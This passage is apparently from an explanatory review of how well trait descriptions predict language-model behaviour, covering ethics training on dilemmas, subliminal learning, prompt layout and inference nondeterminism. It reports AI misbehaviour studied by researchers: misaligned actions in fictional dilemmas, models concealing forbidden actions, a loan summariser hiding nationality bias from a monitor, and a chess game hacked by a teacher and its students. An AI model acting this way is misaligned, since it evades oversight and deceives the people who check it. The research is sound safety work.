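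The persona account predicts these results, but they do not show that a persona caused them. Thousands of stories can also teach a model facts, arguments and a writing style, any of which might affect its choices. The researchers also found that a model trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did much better on these tests. If selecting a persona had completely settled the model's values, its answers to the two questions should have been the same.

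### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid such actions. The obvious method was to generate dilemmas similar to the tests and train the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. They varied whether those responses also explained the ethical reasons. In a separate dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions across the three tests.

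| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row avoided the unethical option, but training on them barely helped. Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as much data, even though the model never acted as an agent in the advice data. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each draft response to follow the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

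A wider automated audit covered situations unlike those in the three tests. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests had reduced misconduct in the tests without a corresponding improvement in the audit. That training changed the test results without changing the broader behaviour they were meant to measure.

The comparison supports using a broad variable such as "acts on ethical principles", since changing how a model advises people also changed how it acted when it had tools. But fine-tuning alters many weights at once, so the experiment did not change a single variable while holding everything else fixed. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives to the user, and the researchers did not show that the same reasons cause its actions. The tests also used fictional scenarios, and most of the experiments used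 models that Anthropic has since replaced.

The effect lasted through some further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm, and the versions that had first been trained on the constitution kept their advantage. This is a favourable case, because the later training rewarded similar conduct. The researchers do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

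### When trained values carry over

What a model learns from examples may depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a description of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values depending on which specification their documents covered, so the alignment examples alone did not determine which values the models would apply in new situations.

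The effects of training a model on desirable traits also differ between models. OpenAI researchers had reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction brought broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the traits improved in subjects that were not part of the training, as did scores on separate alignment tests. The model also became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad character. The same approach had much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

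Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku's circuits, is more pessimistic overall than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computers and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. His update appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when Anthropic had already been using that study's methods on every new production model for some time.

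The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct form of training generalised badly, and they got their successes after trying many datasets and keeping the best. Their best results indicate what is possible on a particular set of tests, while Lindsey describes how training usually turns out. A developer who has trained a model to be honest should therefore expect the change to be narrow until tests in situations very unlike the training suggest otherwise.

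The disagreement also affects how researchers should look for failures. Lindsey argues that they increasingly need to inspect activations because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a developer who infers a trait from a model's written explanations may miss the considerations that determine what the model does. Inspecting activations could reveal them, but only if the researcher has found variables that affect behaviour, not just correlate with it.

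### Forecasts from traits and from past behaviour

A trait is useful in a forecast only if it makes the forecast more accurate than simply assuming that the model will keep doing what it has done on similar prompts. For familiar requests, that assumption is hard to improve on. If an assistant has declined 97 of the last 100 requests of a certain kind, calling it cautious adds little to a forecast for the next one. The studies of values and traits discussed here rarely include this comparison. For instance, Mazeika and colleagues did not test their utility function against a forecast from each model's earlier answers to open questions.

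The case for traits is stronger when conditions change. Two of Kutasov and colleagues' models each took misaligned actions about 1% of the time on the three dilemmas. Judged on that record, they would have seemed equally safe, but the one trained on advice did better in the wider audit. Li and colleagues' models applied different values after identical alignment training. In both cases, however, researchers distinguished the models by how they had been trained, and nobody predicted the difference from a measured trait. Persona vectors might provide such a measurement, and these pairs of models would be a good test of them.

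A trait word can also apply to several different mechanisms that would produce the same observed behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or might have acquired a habit of writing about some nationalities more harshly.

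Calling the model deceptive doesn't settle whether it is planning or following a habit, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A planning model should become more open when it learns that the monitor is gone, while a model following a habit should behave as before. A trait that passes such a test provides information that a count of past summaries does not.

### Where these descriptions have earned reliance

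On present evidence, a fitted utility function is a reasonable guide to a large model's clear stated preferences in its default role, even when the question is reworded. Predictions of close choices should also account for the order of the options, and preferences should be measured again when the model takes on a new character. There is less evidence that the function predicts actions with real consequences, because the studies tested it on what models say.

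Trait descriptions are more useful for choosing interventions than for predicting single replies. The insecure-code experiments and the training on advice both give a developer reason to ask what character a dataset portrays, since that can matter more than the task it teaches. The developer can expect the average rate of some behaviour to change, but has to measure the particular model to find out how large the change is and how far it extends.

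Claude Opus 4.5 took no misaligned actions in Anthropic's tests of fictional dilemmas. That result supports relying on it in similar dilemmas, though the number of trials limits the result's precision. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would take harmful action on its own in situations unlike the tests. An operator who gives a model access to important systems therefore needs to limit what it can do, whatever tests of its character show.

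## Low-level details that change high-level behaviour

Describing a model as honest or cautious leaves out its exact training data, the layout of the prompt and how a server processes that prompt. Any of these can change the model's behaviour, so each limits where the description can be used.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the strangest case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

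1. Give a language model a trait, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Train a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and compare it with a control student trained on lists from a model without the trait.

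The student often acquires the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and they also passed on misalignment this way. In the replication, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

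Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from control lists, and it did barely better than chance. Ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teachers paraphrased texts faithfully, and the students' preference for the teacher's animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of that animal.

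Two lists that both fit the description "random numbers" are interchangeable to a person reading them, but a student model's preferences can depend on which list it was trained on. Conditional irrelevance therefore holds for the human reader but fails for predicting what the student will prefer.

Two models can also realise the same trait without being interchangeable as teachers. "Loves owls" can describe both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that in the original experiments the preference passed between models with the same base and not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) did find weak transfer between different base models. Predicting a teacher's influence therefore requires knowing which weights it started from as well as which trait it has.

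### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a result about a single training step. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small step, Δ = −ε∇L, where L is a loss that is lower when the model has the trait. Let J be the matrix describing how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about JΔ.

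The student takes one small step to match the new outputs. If it minimises the squared difference, its step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size. The trait loss of the student changes by about

∇L · ηJᵀJΔ = −(η/ε)|JΔ|²,

which is never positive. To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the trait, and it moves towards the trait whenever the teacher's change affects the number outputs at all.

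For example, a model might have two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its output on number prompts is u + v, and its liking for owls is u. Training the teacher to like owls raises u to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. Standard training to match this output raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training data never mentioned owls. In a student with a different initialisation, the number output might depend on weights that have no effect on its liking for owls, or the opposite effect.

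The proof covers only the start of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep moving the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights but saw only random noise and imitated only the teacher's spare outputs. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

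At most steps, the update that improved the imitation also slightly improved digit recognition. The directions that improved each were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each update, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10% while the imitation improved as before. Nearly all of the transfer had come from this small overlap, which added up because it consistently favoured digit recognition.

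### What transfers, and when

Later experiments tested more complex behaviours than favouring an animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher hacked a computer chess game to cheat. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A developer could not have detected either behaviour by screening the number lists for references to French, chess or hacking, because they contained none.

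The effect is far from universal. Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect in van der Weijden and colleagues' replication. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a system prompt in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

The training method matters too. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits the number of independent directions in the correction. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate (step size) for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the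 lowest ranks transferred most. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% when they trained all the weights. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly, so subliminal learning does not depend on LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show its new preference only under the system prompt used in training. The table shows how often Qwen students named wolves after being trained at rank 8 on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The baseline is 8.9%.

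| System prompt in training | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 18.8% | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| None | 18.0% | 1.6% | 19.9% |

Someone who tested the student in the top row only as "Qwen" would have concluded that it disliked wolves. The statement "This model loves wolves" is true of it under one background condition and false under another, but doesn't specify the condition.

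### The layout of a prompt

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites an earlier finding that changing a prompt's spacing, separators and capital letters, without changing the request, moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. If such trivial details mattered this much, claims such as "this model is good at science questions" would be nearly useless.

Much of that sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) asked seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On one science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under a rigid scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 replies from four models,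 likewise traces much of the variation in accuracy to whether a program could parse the reply.

A model's average score may be nearly independent of the template even when its answers to particular questions are not. Hua and colleagues had people mark the model's replies to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The model was either always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 48% for the hardest science questions.

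Layout also matters more in long prompts. Eliav wrote a reference book about an invented universe and gave the same facts to models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as markdown, plain text, prose and tables. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in every layout up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between layouts, and the best layout for one model could be the worst for another. Close to their limits, models mostly failed by refusing to answer. They never invented an answer to any of 5,760 questions about facts missing from the book. In this experiment, testing only short prompts would not have revealed that layout affects recall in longer ones.

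### Different outputs at temperature zero

A model's output can vary for the same prompt even when developers set its temperature to zero to make the output repeatable. At that setting, the program always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

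In 2025, Horace He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines identified dependence on batch size as the main reason a language model gives different replies to identical requests. According to a forum summary of their work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. After they made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

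Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect token by token by running a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%), but never when they repeated the run alone. All 62 changes occurred where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of predictions.

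Rare changes add up because each token becomes part of the text that determines the next one. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 53% of 400-token replies would diverge somewhere. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed between the two batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced that share to 38.1% by training the model to leave larger gaps between its top two scores, which lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

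The closure condition fails when the batch size varies. Identical tokens then no longer produce identical activations, so the transcript doesn't determine the next token when two candidates are nearly tied.

### Noise and systematic shifts

Some of these details only add noise to a high-level outcome, while others push it in one direction. Batch size probably only adds noise, because it varies from request to request and could tip a near-tie in either direction. A model that declines 80% of certain requests on a quiet server should therefore decline about 80% on a busy one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted changed tokens and did not test this, but an operator could test it by comparing refusal rates at different loads.

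In subliminal learning, the teacher's numbers move the student towards the same preference across many questions, so asking more questions makes the shift easier to see instead of averaging it away. To predict the student's answers, we have to update the high-level variable itself.

Prompt layout can act as noise or as a systematic shift, depending on whether it varies freely in use or is fixed. Suppose an assistant declines 95% of a certain kind of request in half of all layouts and 65% in the other half. A company whose customers write in every layout will see a rate of about 80% and can treat layout as noise. A company that puts every request into one fixed template will see either 95% or 65%, so the 80% average will be wrong by 15 points.

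Noise can also matter when an action happens only once. If "archive" and "delete" are nearly tied as an agent's next command, the number of other users on the server could determine which one the agent runs.

### The case for studying networks from the top down

Researchers discovered most of these effects by changing a detail and observing the output, without examining the network's circuits. This fits the view Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and few psychologists count each neuron's contribution to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with the high-level properties of models.

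They also doubt that a detailed explanation could be short enough to use. A leading model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, they argue, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A summary would be easier to read if it left out the unusual cases, but those cases are often the dangerous ones.

Their other argument rests on the field's record. They cite a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, whose results barely changed after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In a study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find the components behind one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into interpretable features, after the autoencoders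 did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The record is a good reason for caution about any particular circuit. The argument from size is weaker, because an explanation of one behaviour does not have to reproduce the whole model. The three-variable model of Haiku's refusal, for example, predicts the effects of some interventions. The point about unusual cases also counts against high-level descriptions, because the description "honest" leaves out even more of those cases than a circuit diagram does.

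Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change properties such as honesty. This approach still studies what happens inside a network, so they disagree with mechanistic researchers mainly about the unit of study.

### Where the high-level regularity breaks

A natural reply is that internal analysis is most useful where high-level regularities fail. Subliminal learning is a good test of this, because reading the number lists doesn't reveal which traits will transfer or why the teacher and student need the same base model.

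In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) partly answered both questions by finding an internal variable. They measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations, and called it the teacher's vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

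They could also predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they added the animal's vector to the original model's activations and recorded how often the model named that animal. The more often it did, the more strongly the preference later transferred to a student (correlation 0.75). For four animals, adding the vector had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. A developer could run this check before training anything. The need for a shared base model also makes sense, because different models represent the same concept with different directions.

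This account also has limits. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs low-rank training and an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but Feng and colleagues got transfer without either by using more data. Dubiński and colleagues then found skills that a single vector only partly captures. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its student learned some of this skill from unrelated text. On inputs within the training range, the student and the best vector they could find each explained just under 40% of the variation in the right answers. Outside that range, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%. A mechanism, like a trait, can therefore be a high-level description that holds only over a limited range.

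This case partly supports both sides. Researchers had to look inside the network, but they found a pattern across thousands of activations, which is the kind of object Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

### Using one level to constrain another

In 2024, He and colleagues applied Marr's three levels to neural networks and proposed that researchers work at several levels, using each to narrow the search at the others. Knowing what a system is for rules out many algorithms, and knowing its parts rules out algorithms those parts could not run. When descriptions at different levels conflict, at least one needs more work. They warn that complete low-level data can't replace this process, since a full map of a worm's neurons and their connections did not explain how the worm behaves.

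Hu and colleagues more recently proposed that researchers treat the choice of level as a hypothesis and be ready to find that they started at the wrong one.

Nief and colleagues' study of system prompts follows this pattern, although they did not present it as an example. They found in behavioural tests that a student's preference mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. This suggested that the words of the prompt were activating the preference, so they looked at those words inside the network. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, and applying it everywhere except there removed nearly all of it. That result led them to test behaviour again with other prompts. Training and testing with a prompt that named Claude instead of Qwen often strengthened the effect, while prompts without a clear name usually weakened it.

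### Stating where a description has been tested

These results suggest what a claim about a model should include. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores varied with batch size for texts of 384 tokens but not for texts of 512, so they call any reported rate of changed tokens meaningless without the text length and batch size. The same standard can apply to traits. Instead of "the model is cautious", a developer could write:

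- *Outcome:* it declined 291 of 300 requests for help with breaking into someone's account.
- *Model and settings:* these weights, at temperature zero, with the default system prompt.
- *Inputs:* English prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, in 12 layouts drawn at random from a published list.
- *Interventions:* rewording the request and changing the layout, but not steering the activations.
- *Not tested:* other system prompts, longer conversations, use of tools, or any further training.

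A large number of trials can make a test seem broader than it is. Running 300 requests in a single layout gives a lot of information about that layout but almost none about the others. Even if the model behaves well in all 12 randomly chosen layouts, up to 22% of the layouts on the list could still cause failures, at the 95% confidence level.

Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how developers will use it, because the same lists can leave a student model unchanged under one training method and give it a strong new preference under another. A claim that a dataset is safe should therefore specify the base model and training method it applies to, and a developer who changes either one has to test again.
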